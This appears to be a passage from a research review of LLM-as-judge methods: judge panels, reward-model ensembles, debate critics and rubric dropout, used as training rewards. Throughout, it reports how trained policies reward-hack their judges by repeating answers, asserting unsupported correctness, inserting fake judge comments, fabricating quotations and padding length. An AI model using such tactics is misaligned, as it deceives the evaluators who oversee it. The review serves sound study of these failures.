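The auditor's model largely determined the result. Two versions of the procedure with the same auditor reached the same result on 85–95% of claims, even when the other roles used different models. When the other roles used the same models but the auditors differed in size, two versions agreed on only 72–75% of claims.

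Replacing the large Qwen auditor with Gemma didn't make the procedure more independent of the large Qwen judge. When this judge got a claim wrong and the procedure still ruled on it, the procedure was also wrong in 24 of 52 cases with the Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with Gemma. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement the researchers had expected. Even when the procedure is split into separate roles, if one model decides what counts, its errors pass through to the verdict.

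Even a different kind of model may make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with a decision model called Jev. In 82 of 83 cases where Jev was confidently wrong and every language model had given a verdict, the median verdict of three language models was the same wrong answer. Some of these cases may be labeling mistakes, which would also make every judge look wrong at once. On the seven task sets with graded scores, no panel that used the median clearly beat the best single judge.

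Agreement between different models can also reflect a shared assumption about the world. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries two versions of something on its users. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results. Panels that mixed models or prompts did about as well as panels that didn't.

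### Independence and accuracy

Low correlation isn't enough to make a judge useful, because a judge can differ from the others simply by making more mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' test, a Nemotron model's errors least resembled the small Qwen model's, with a score of 0.28. But the Nemotron model was right about only 99 of the 300 claims, compared with 186 for Qwen.

A bad enough judge makes an average worse even if its errors are independent. If one judge's error has a variance of 1 and another's has a variance of 4, their plain average has a variance of (1 + 4)/4 = 1.25, which is worse than using the better judge alone. Giving the better judge four times the weight reduces the variance to 0.8, but a developer needs a reference measure to find the right weights. On MNLI, removing one judge improved the accuracy of Kohli's panel in six of nine cases.

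Choosing only the most accurate judges isn't ideal either, because they tend to make the same errors. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two members. For every task and panel size, some replacement improved accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, while making the judges' errors 25–56% more diverse by the researchers' measure. The models they removed ranked between first and sixth in accuracy, and the replacements between 15th and 32nd. They chose and tested the panels on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones.

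Judges whose errors look nearly independent on average can still share the error that a policy exploits. Five judges with an average error correlation of 0.1 are equivalent to about 3.6 independent judges, but if none can look up a citation, they may all accept the same invented study. On that kind of answer, they're little better than one judge. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak and strong judges made similar types of mistakes, as did the five judges in Yue and Vance's jury. A developer therefore needs to measure how often the judges fail together on each kind of wrong answer the policy writes, which an average over a general benchmark doesn't show.

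## Panels used as the training reward

Several teams have trained policies against more than one judge at a time. The combined rewards were usually harder to exploit than a single judge's, but in long runs policies still learned to give answers that most of the judges overrated.

### Ensembles of reward models

The earliest evidence comes from ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment by Gao and colleagues with five small reward models instead of one. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold standard and labelled the pairs of answers used to train the five. They all trained on the same data and differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. In some runs, the researchers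 flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

Coste and colleagues tried three ways of combining the scores. One was the mean, another was the lowest of the five, and the last subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. The final gold score was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. With noisy labels, the gold score still began to fall under the plain mean, but not under the other two rules.

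In reinforcement learning, taking the minimum score and penalising disagreement both reduced the decline, but removed it only when the researchers also added a small penalty on drift from the starting model. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times as large to avoid the decline, which lowered the final score. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when a policy trained against their mean, but only about 20% when the reward penalised disagreement. This suggests that the first policy was exploiting individual models' mistakes, which an ensemble can correct.

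However, the design left little room for shared mistakes. The gold model was right by definition, so the five models couldn't all learn the same biases from human annotators. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion.

The Google researchers pretrained a language model called T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes. The five copies at each size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members didn't.

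The 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the best answers. When two of the largest models each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. The table shows results for summaries of Reddit posts, using the mean of five scores. The first column shows how often a chosen summary beat the starting policy's, and the other columns show average scores after reinforcement learning with the weakest drift penalty. A larger reward model judged the comparisons and provided the average scores.

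| Reward | Best of 64 summaries (3B reward models) | Training, 3B | Training, 770M | Training, 220M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 1.73 | 1.43 | −1.78 |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% | 2.36 | 1.56 | −1.31 |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% | 2.37 | 2.04 | −0.82 |

Ensembles helped at every size. Varying the pretraining within an ensemble made a clear difference for the two smaller sizes but almost none for the largest models in reinforcement learning. The smallest models remained exploitable even in the best ensemble. When the researchers relaxed the drift penalty from 0.03 to 0.01, the score fell from −0.34 to −0.82. The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, which had not seen those data, to compare the outputs, they found more reward hacking.

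Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the ensembles had failed to prevent, and found five:

- In dialogue, about half of the answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The longest passage those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles, which training rewarded for factual consistency, became shorter.
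- The news summaries also left out numbers.

Policies trained on individual members picked up the same habits, although only three of the five members made lists as common as the ensemble did. The reward models were wrong in the same direction on outputs far from their training data, so their agreement made the scores look trustworthy. A summary can easily seem accurate by leaving out numbers, because it then contains less that could be false. None of these habits is persuasion by fabrication or pressure, but they show that varying only the random seed doesn't produce enough variety.

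*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a formal version of this result. As an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, its optimal policy approaches the optimal policy for the true reward. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the optimal one for their biased average, so a larger ensemble leads to the wrong policy more reliably.

### Empty assertions that convinced a panel

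Judges from different developers differ in much more than a random seed, so they might be harder to fool through training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested this after seeing a policy persuade a single judge with empty claims. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, on school mathematics problems. The judge saw the problem, the solution and then the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes". In the main runs, the judge was the policy itself, so its parameters changed during training.

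Accuracy at first rose from about 30% to more than 90%, almost exactly as it did in training with an answer key. But when Rentschler and Roberts kept training long after accuracy had levelled off, it dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise.

The solutions from late in training had little to do with the problems. They repeated the final answer many times or added phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". In one problem, a customer has ordered $15 of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the correct answer is 3. The policy gave 12 as the answer before doing any working. It then added up the order to $18 instead of $15 and wrote 18 − 18 + 12 = 12.

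These phrases are a mild form of manipulation, like the unsupported claims of correctness in *OPD Before RL*. Rentschler and Roberts attribute the phrases' success to acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

The researchers then replaced the single judge with a panel of four: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo, all from different developers. The reward was the average of the four logarithms. The reward rose more smoothly than before, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The policy had again learned to write empty templates, and most of the judges endorsed them.

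This result is more surprising because the reward averages the logarithms of the judges' probabilities, so one very low probability reduces it a great deal. Suppose three judges give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The ordinary average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to all four giving about 0.29. The policy probably succeeded because none of the four judges gave "Yes" a very low probability for its templates.

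The panel was weak, though: its largest member had about 12 billion parameters, and one member was the policy itself. In a separate test, accuracy had already begun to fall when SmolLM3 was the only judge. Variety didn't make up for the judges' weakness, but better judges are less likely to accept a bare assertion, and the experiment didn't test how a varied panel of strong judges would do. Rentschler and Roberts identified the templates by reading solutions and didn't count them, so their results can't show whether the panel made empty assertions less common at any given stage.

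### Known answers on a few prompts

Giving the single judge a few correct answers worked better than adding three judges. When Rentschler and Roberts showed it the correct answer on a random 10% of the training problems, accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run. When they showed it the answer on only 1% of problems, or about one in each batch of 96, accuracy slipped slightly but didn't collapse.

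Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the judge's standard of correctness, but the size of the rewards may be a simpler explanation. The reward is the natural log of the probability the judge gives to "Yes". Suppose the policy has learned to convince the judge, so that every solution gets a probability between 0.90 and 0.99. The rewards for two solutions to the same problem then differ by at most about 0.1. If the judge is given the correct answer, it might assign 0.99 to a right solution and 0.01 to a wrong one, and the rewards would differ by about 4.6. A problem with a known answer would then have nearly 50 times as much influence on training as an ordinary one.

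This depends on how the training method scales rewards. Rentschler and Roberts subtracted the group's average reward but, unlike standard GRPO, didn't divide by the standard deviation. That division would make the two problems count about equally, so a developer who uses standard GRPO may need known answers for more than 1% of prompts, though nobody has tested this.

The known answers probably also helped because all the problems were of one type. The policy couldn't distinguish the solutions the judge would check from the rest, so low rewards for empty assertions on some problems would discourage them on all problems. If a developer has known answers only for mathematics but also trains on medical advice, the policy may learn to be honest only about mathematics. Williams and colleagues' therapy model learned a similar distinction and misled only the 2% of users who rewarded it.

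A developer with a limited budget for expert labels also has to choose which outputs to label. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, presents a method that uses a small number of labelled outputs to correct the judge's scores before training begins. Labelling a random sample of the starting policy's outputs can fail, because the judge's worst mistakes may be on outputs that policy rarely produces. The researchers instead sample outputs that a policy might produce after training against the judge. They choose the sample to limit how bad the final policy could be if the judge's scores are off by a bounded amount.

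They tested this on clinical notes and on a controlled task about sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear. In both, correcting the judge with these outputs reduced reward hacking, while ordinary samples did not. Sycophancy is closer to manipulation than list-making is, so the result is encouraging for persuasive errors. But the method needs an expert who can recognise false claims in the outputs, and a skilful fabrication could mislead the expert too.

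### Averages, confidence and disputed answers

Michael Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, made the most direct comparison of single judges and panels as training rewards in *Judging the Judges: Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards*. (Soumik's paper on formatting has the same main title.) The team trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric, and changed only the judges.

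The choice of judge mattered a great deal. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, policies each trained against one of five judges scored between 0.296 and 0.339, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The researchers then paired judges from different developers.

Training on the average of the ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave a policy that scored 0.307, compared with 0.296 for Gemini alone and 0.338 for DeepSeek alone. A developer who knew which judge was better would therefore have done better to use it alone. *LLMs as a Jury*, which had panels vote on answers without any training, likewise found that voting did not beat the strongest member when the members' abilities were very unequal.

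Liu, Harrington and colleagues improved on the plain average in two ways, one of which was to ignore disputed answers. If the two judges' ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the answer received the average reward of the undisputed answers in its group, so it had no effect on the update. With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, this removed about 5% of answers and raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347.

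The other change gave more weight to confident judges. The researchers read the probability *p*(*k*) that a judge assigned to each rating *k* and calculated

expected rating *E* = Σ *k* *p*(*k*), and weight = 1 / (1 + variance of the rating).

If one judge assigns all its probability to a rating of 4, its weight is 1. If the other assigns equal probability to 2 and 4, its expected rating is 3, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted average is (4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 ≈ 3.67, compared with a plain average of 3.5. Gemini didn't provide these probabilities, so the researchers used DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini. Weighting alone gave 0.330, slightly below the score for either judge by itself. Combining weighting with ignoring disputed answers gave 0.364, the best result.

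Further runs paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. In one dispute from the logs, the question was whether a mother's need for bone marrow could override her child's refusal to donate it. The rubric required the answer to respect the refusal. The policy's answer included the claim that overriding it "can be justified", yet GPT-4o-mini rated the answer 4.99 out of 5, while DeepSeek rated it 1.96. Across 25,600 answers from four two-judge runs, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher rating in 99.6% of the disputed cases. The filter was therefore mostly removing answers that GPT-4o-mini had rated leniently.

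### A test grader that sat on the winning panel

GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so the best panel partly rewarded answers for matching the test grader's preferences. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledged this and had GLM-5.3-Flash, a model from another developer, regrade the same answers.

| Training judges | Graded by GPT-4o-mini | Graded by GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 0.296 | 0.285 |
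| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 | Not reported |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, ignoring disputes | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, ignoring disputes | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The best panel still ranked first, 2.3 points ahead of DeepSeek alone. The policy trained against GPT-4o-mini lost 3.1 points under the new grader, which suggests that it had partly learned to produce outputs that GPT-4o-mini in particular scores highly. The panel of Gemini and DeepSeek fell below DeepSeek alone, so ignoring disputes no longer seemed enough to beat the best single judge.

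The result for the best panel also depends on details that shouldn't matter so much. When the same pair gave whole-number ratings and the researchers still ignored disputes, the score was only 0.295. For Gemini and DeepSeek, they tried several thresholds on 1,000 of the test questions:

| Share of answers ignored | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.314 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 5% | 0.330 |
| 9% | 0.301 |
| 14% | 0.251 |

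It's hard to see why ignoring 2% of answers should do harm and ignoring 5% should help. Some of the difference is probably due to chance in training. The paper's confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of test questions, but not for variation between repeated training runs.

A test with an answer key avoids the grader problem. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the policy trained with the best panel scored 41.2% over five training runs, and the policy trained with the best single judge scored 40.6%. The difference wasn't statistically significant. The researchers also retested one policy of each type after shuffling the answer options ten times. The panel-trained policy scored 39.3%, the one trained with the best single judge 38.4%, and the untrained model 37.0%.

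Judging a run of 6,400 answers cost $4.46 with the panel, compared with $18.42 with GPT-4o as the single judge. The panel also led to a higher medical score than GPT-4o did. But each run lasted only 100 steps. In other experiments, the most serious exploits took hundreds of steps to appear, so these runs may have ended too early to show them.

### How much each judge rewarded length

Liu, Harrington and colleagues also measured how much longer the policies' medical answers became. On the 1,000-question subset, which cut off every answer at about 4,000 characters of scored text, the averages were:

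| Training judge | Average length in characters | Answers that reached the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1,610 | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3,016 | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3,869 | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4,260 | 76% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4,742 | 97% |

Training against any judge in the table made answers much longer, though by very different amounts. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b scored 0.208 on this subset, below the untrained model, but 0.322 on the full test, where its answers could be longer. A panel can moderate the preference for long answers if one member has a weaker preference for them. Among the panels, training against the pair that included Gemini and ignored disputes led to the shortest answers.

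A direct penalty on length did more. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, it cut the average answer from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314. Fine-tuning only a small set of added parameters also kept answers short, averaging 1,629 characters, with a score of 0.295. Developers can correct a preference that judges share without using a panel if they can identify and measure it, but invented studies are much harder to measure than length.

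### What each rule does to a shared error

The rules for combining judges differ mainly in how they treat disagreement. Suppose four judges score answers from 1 to 10 and accept any answer they score 5 or higher. The table compares the rules on four answers. Three are bad answers that deserve a 3: the first fools one judge, the second fools three, and the third fools all four. The last is a good answer that deserves an 8, but one judge misunderstands it.

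| Rule | One judge fooled (10, 3, 3, 3) | Three fooled (9, 9, 9, 3) | All fooled (9, 9, 9, 9) | One too harsh (3, 8, 8, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.75 | 7.5 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 3.83 | 6.83 | 9 | 6.28 |
| Majority | Reject | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Unanimity | Reject | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Ignore disputes | No effect | No effect | 9 | No effect |

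Averaging the judges' scores lets one badly fooled judge raise the reward. Taking the lowest score or requiring unanimity is safest when at least one judge is not fooled, but either rule also lets one mistaken judge block good answers. Majority voting corrects isolated mistakes in both directions but fails once most judges are wrong. In the majority vote of five that Yue and Vance tested, 76–88% of the right answers that one judge rejected were also rejected by at least two of three others.

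When three of four judges are fooled, taking the minimum rating penalises the answer. Filtering out disputes only prevents training from reinforcing it, so the policy never learns that the answer was bad. Liu, Harrington and colleagues warn that the filter could discard cases in which a single judge correctly notices a safety problem. In their logs, one judge was nearly always the more lenient, so taking the minimum would have meant using the stricter judge's rating in almost every dispute.

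The rules for combining scores have often performed about equally. Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the mean, the median and more cautious rules. The mean was usually best or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall. But Coste and colleagues found that the cautious rules did clearly better when labels were noisy. Random labelling errors affect each reward model differently, so usually at least one member of the panel doesn't overrate a bad answer.

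None of the rules changes the result when every judge is fooled. Zhou tested the strictest rule, unanimity, with a panel of a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model. The panel judged the small Qwen model that had learned to write convincing wrong answers to school mathematics problems. In the first run, all three judges accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. After training they also accepted about 64% of the right answers, so the panel's approval was very weak evidence that an answer was right. Over three repetitions of the training, the panel accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers afterwards.

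Correlated errors explain only part of this failure, because training against one judge also made the answers more convincing to all three. After training, the judges individually accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, they would still have unanimously accepted 47% (0.91 × 0.57 × 0.92), compared with 24% before training.

Zhou also trained a policy directly on the panel's unanimous verdict, but a judge outside the panel then became even more inclined to accept the policy's wrong answers. A policy that has to satisfy three judges may learn what persuades all of them, which could also persuade a fourth. If this result holds more widely, training against a panel could make the remaining errors harder for another judge to catch. However, the experiment was a harsh test because the policy had to answer without reasoning first.

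A proof in the same paper shows why changing the rule doesn't help. It assumes that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that the panel never switches from acceptance to rejection because one judge became more favourable. Under these assumptions, the panel is also more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and it accepts any wrong answer that convinces every judge.

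The mean, minimum, majority and unanimity rules all meet the second condition. The rule of ignoring disputes fails it, because a higher score from one judge can create a dispute. However, there is no dispute when all the judges are convinced. The proof doesn't cover a judge that responds to something other than plausibility, such as whether a cited study exists.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have both varied the mix of judges in training and counted how often the policy manipulated them. Zhou measured how many wrong answers the judges accepted, but not which features made those answers convincing. Liu, Harrington and colleagues measured quality and length. Wei and colleagues counted fabrications, but trained each prosecutor against only one juror. Liu and colleagues, whose policy learned to invent rules, suggest a panel of judges or prompts as one idea for future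 work.

The Old Bailey experiment is a good starting point because its fixed lists of evidence make it possible to count fabrications. A policy could answer questions about each case and justify its answers, and the judges could score the quality of its responses without seeing the list. This would be closer to ordinary RLAIF than rewarding the policy for changing a juror's mind. As in the original study, an auditor with the list would count invented facts, distorted evidence and uses of pressure in each answer. The auditor should come from a model family not used on any panel, and people should check a sample that includes answers from the most heavily trained policies.

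The policy would train separately against:

- one judge
- the same judge asked four times
- four judges from one model family
- four judges from different families
- four judges selected because they rarely accept the same fabricated answers.

The judges would need similar accuracy in all five conditions. Otherwise, a panel might do better only because it contained a stronger member, as the comparison of Gemini and DeepSeek shows. Each condition would also need several repetitions and should run well past 700 steps, where the invented rules appeared in Liu and colleagues' experiment. At the rates that Liu, Harrington and colleagues paid for two judges, judging 700 steps of 64 answers would cost about $31, not counting the computing for training and the longer prompts that court cases require.

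If fabrication spreads mainly because particular judges are lenient, it should grow more slowly with judges from different families, and most slowly with the selected panel. If it spreads because no judge can check the evidence, it should grow at about the same rate in all five conditions.

To show how much the rule for combining scores matters, a further condition could give the list of evidence to only one of the four judges. Suppose an invented fact gains 2 points from each of the three judges without the list and loses 6 points from the judge with it. Averaging the scores cancels out the gains and the loss, so training would not discourage invented facts. If the reward is instead the lowest score, the informed judge's score decides it.

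## Critics and other additions to the judge's information

A judge can miss an error that it would probably recognise if it were pointed out. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example from a run on school mathematics problems. The policy correctly calculated that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and a larger judge accepted the solution. A critic could point to the error in the last line, which additional judges might also overlook.

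### A critic rewarded for refuting the solution

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a training method in 2018. In a debate, AI models argue against each other in front of a judge. Kenton and colleagues trained a policy this way on their competition-style mathematics problems and compared it with their single-judge run. The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy started slightly below that but soon passed it, so the judge spent most of the run assessing a stronger model.

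Each problem went through four steps:

1. The policy, acting as solver, reasoned in private and wrote a visible solution.
2. The same policy, acting as critic, read the problem and the solution and wrote a short critique.
3. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct.
4. The solver received the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic received 1 − *r*.

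If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver gets 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The critic gains what the solver loses, so it is rewarded for finding any flaw the judge will accept. The solver keeps a high reward only if its solutions withstand the critique.

Without the critic, the solver became openly manipulative. It used authoritative language, declared problems flawed, and inserted fake comments from the judge or the critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted more unjustified claims. With the critic, the solver still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but Kenton and colleagues did not see the same manipulation.

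Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% in training on the answer key. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap between the single judge and the answer key. A gain of two points is small, and Kenton and colleagues put more weight on how long it lasted. With the critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak, while the single-judge run declined. That is a practical advantage when there is no answer key to show when to stop.

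The critic may not account for all of this stability. To keep the two roles in balance, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train the solver. The solver therefore changed more slowly than in the single-judge run, which could have delayed the hacking. Slower training doesn't easily explain the higher peak. A single-judge run slowed by the same amount would show how much of the stability came from the critic. The comparison is also based on only four runs with the critic, three without it and one with the answer key.

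### Why only the first answer is kept

After training, developers would use only the solver's first answer and discard the critique. The critic exists to make the training reward more accurate, so Kenton and colleagues mostly don't mind how it behaves as long as the solver improves. In their blog post, they compare it to a defence attorney who argues the case whatever the facts, and accept that it may lie. A critic that conceded too easily would let weak solutions through.

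However, one network acts as both solver and critic, so the model that developers deploy has also practised winning arguments. The Old Bailey prosecutors carried habits from their training into unrelated persuasion tasks, and something similar could happen here. Kenton and colleagues report no sign of it in the solver's first answers, but they tested only mathematics. Using separate networks would reduce the risk but double the memory needed for the models.

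### When the critic exploits the judge

The critic was instructed to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely conceded, and it behaved the same way when instructed to argue against every solution. Some critiques identified steps the solver had skipped. Others quibbled about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. The critic also used bold type and capital letters and demanded that the judge reject solutions for "catastrophic" flaws.

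In early trials without a word limit, the critiques grew longer, the critic won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. A solver can't learn when all its solutions lose. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any possible objection. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the game balanced but leave little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless developers restrict it.

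Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained a Qwen model as both solver and critic on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, and reward hacking got worse. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, and Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to make the task hard enough. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to point out, so spurious critiques may often be its only way to earn a reward.

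A solver can improve even while the judge's verdicts get worse. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic's bluster reduces these figures to 50% and 10%. The judge then rejects half of the right solutions, but the average reward is still 0.4 higher for a right solution than for a wrong one, so the solver has the same incentive to be right. The bluster does more damage if it reduces this difference, for example because the judge believes false objections to right solutions more readily than true objections to wrong ones.

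Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then fabricated quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver write a rebuttal brought the weakened judge's accuracy almost back to the level the ordinary judge reached with a critic, although the rebuttals also used capital letters and accusations. A rebuttal did not improve the ordinary judge's accuracy.

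The weaker judge led to faster hacking, and Kenton and colleagues argue that the problem worsens when the judge is less capable than the policy. The judge's absolute ability may matter more than its ability relative to the policy. In Wang's 12 pairings of policies and judges, judges that were better at telling right solutions from wrong ones were fooled less in the end (a correlation of −0.69), and the gap in ability between policy and judge had no clear effect. But only one of these judges was smaller than the policy, so the experiment provides little evidence about the case that most concerns Kenton and colleagues, where the judge is less capable than the policy.

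### Persuasion without an opponent

An earlier experiment helps explain what the opponent contributes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had a small Llama model argue for one of two answers to a question about a short story. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo trained on human verdicts, could read only the parts of the story that the model quoted. The researchers trained one version of the Llama model to win debates against a copy of itself and another, the "consultant", to persuade the judge with no opponent.

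Training made both the consultant and the debaters more persuasive. The consultant convinced the judge 36% of the time before training and about 50% afterward, but the judge became no better at identifying the right answer. With the trained debaters, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. After training, the debaters quoted 96% more words and the consultant quoted 70% fewer, though the consultant's figure varied a lot. By the end, 98% of the quoted material in the consultant's second speech had already appeared in its first.

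Some of what the consultant learned also worked only on the judge it was trained against. When GPT-4o judged the same models, success rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for the debaters and 0.51 for the consultants. A varied panel might therefore have resisted some of the consultant's tactics, but it would have helped less with the missing evidence, because none of its judges could read the story.

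Arnesen and colleagues also varied what the judge saw. The table shows its accuracy averaged over different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately and then combined | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate in which each side could reply | 77% |

Most of the benefit came from seeing the evidence for both answers, and the replies added little. But when Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two competing solutions without a critic, the policy exploited the judge faster than in the single-judge run. In the story experiment, one of the two answers was always right, and the judge had quotations to compare. Two mathematics solutions can both be wrong, in which case the judge may choose the one that looks better.

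### What a critic can and cannot correct

A critic helps only if it has information the judge lacks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that critiques improved verdicts when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The researchers' blog post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, reports improvements on code and logic problems when, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 argued and Opus 4.5 judged. Judges that failed to improve either summarised the critique without engaging with it or were already as good as the critic at spotting errors.

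All these pairings used models from one family. A reader commenting on *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that a related critic and judge might miss the same errors, and the researchers replied that they thought this was likely. A critic from another family might find more errors, but it would be harder to train together with the policy.

The evidence conflicts on whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, adding a critic removed the usual pattern in which approval rises while accuracy falls, and optimising the critic further brought no statistically significant gain. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, using frozen critics worked no better than using a single judge. The first experiment selected the best of several outputs instead of training the models, so the solver had less chance to learn what a fixed critic would miss.

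Debate is also less reliable outside mathematics and code. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for true and false statements about little-known scientific developments. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. Adding AI judges did not significantly improve accuracy, whether they voted or discussed the debate.

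When identical AI judges discussed their answers in groups, members of a minority who had started with the right answer abandoned it more often than members of a wrong minority corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in groups of different models, which gives some support for varied panels. But Carro and colleagues didn't train any models, and their debaters had to defend assigned positions, so the critic in RLAIF might behave differently.

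A critic can therefore correct some shared errors. If every judge on a panel overlooks a faulty sum, one critique can point it out to all of them. A shared false belief is harder to correct. In the bridge example, a critic could object that the bridge opened in 1932, but a judge that believes it opened in 1931 would probably reject the objection, and the critic would get no reward. Kenton and colleagues found a similar obstacle when they trained critics with the answer key. The critics learned to recognise wrong solutions fairly well, but were slow to get better at convincing the judge.

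A critic with no search tool can claim that a cited study is invented, but its reward gives it the same reason to say this about a real study, so the judge learns little from the objection unless the critic can show a record. The Old Bailey penalty relied on an auditor that had the list of evidence. A critic would need similar access, and the judge would need to see what the critic had found.

On tasks without answer keys, training a critic requires no extra labels, but it does require generating critiques, giving the judge longer transcripts and training for more steps. The word limit could be harder to set on these tasks. Kenton and colleagues could see accuracy collapse without a limit because they had the answers. When there are no answers, they suggest checking results with a stronger judge that takes no part in training, but the refusals with invented rules show that a policy can fool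 such a judge too.

### Changing the rubric at every step

When the reward comes from a rubric, the policy can exploit the same criteria throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to prevent this by ignoring a random share of each rubric's criteria at every training step. The rewards for all answers to a prompt used the same remaining criteria, so training could still compare the answers. The method needed no extra judging because the judge already scored the whole rubric in one call.

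They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the models' answers to separate test questions to provide a reference score. Without dropout, the reference score of the largest medical model (8 billion parameters) peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for it rose to 72%. The table shows the 8-billion-parameter models' average reference scores between steps 400 and 600.

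| Criteria ignored | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 57.4% |

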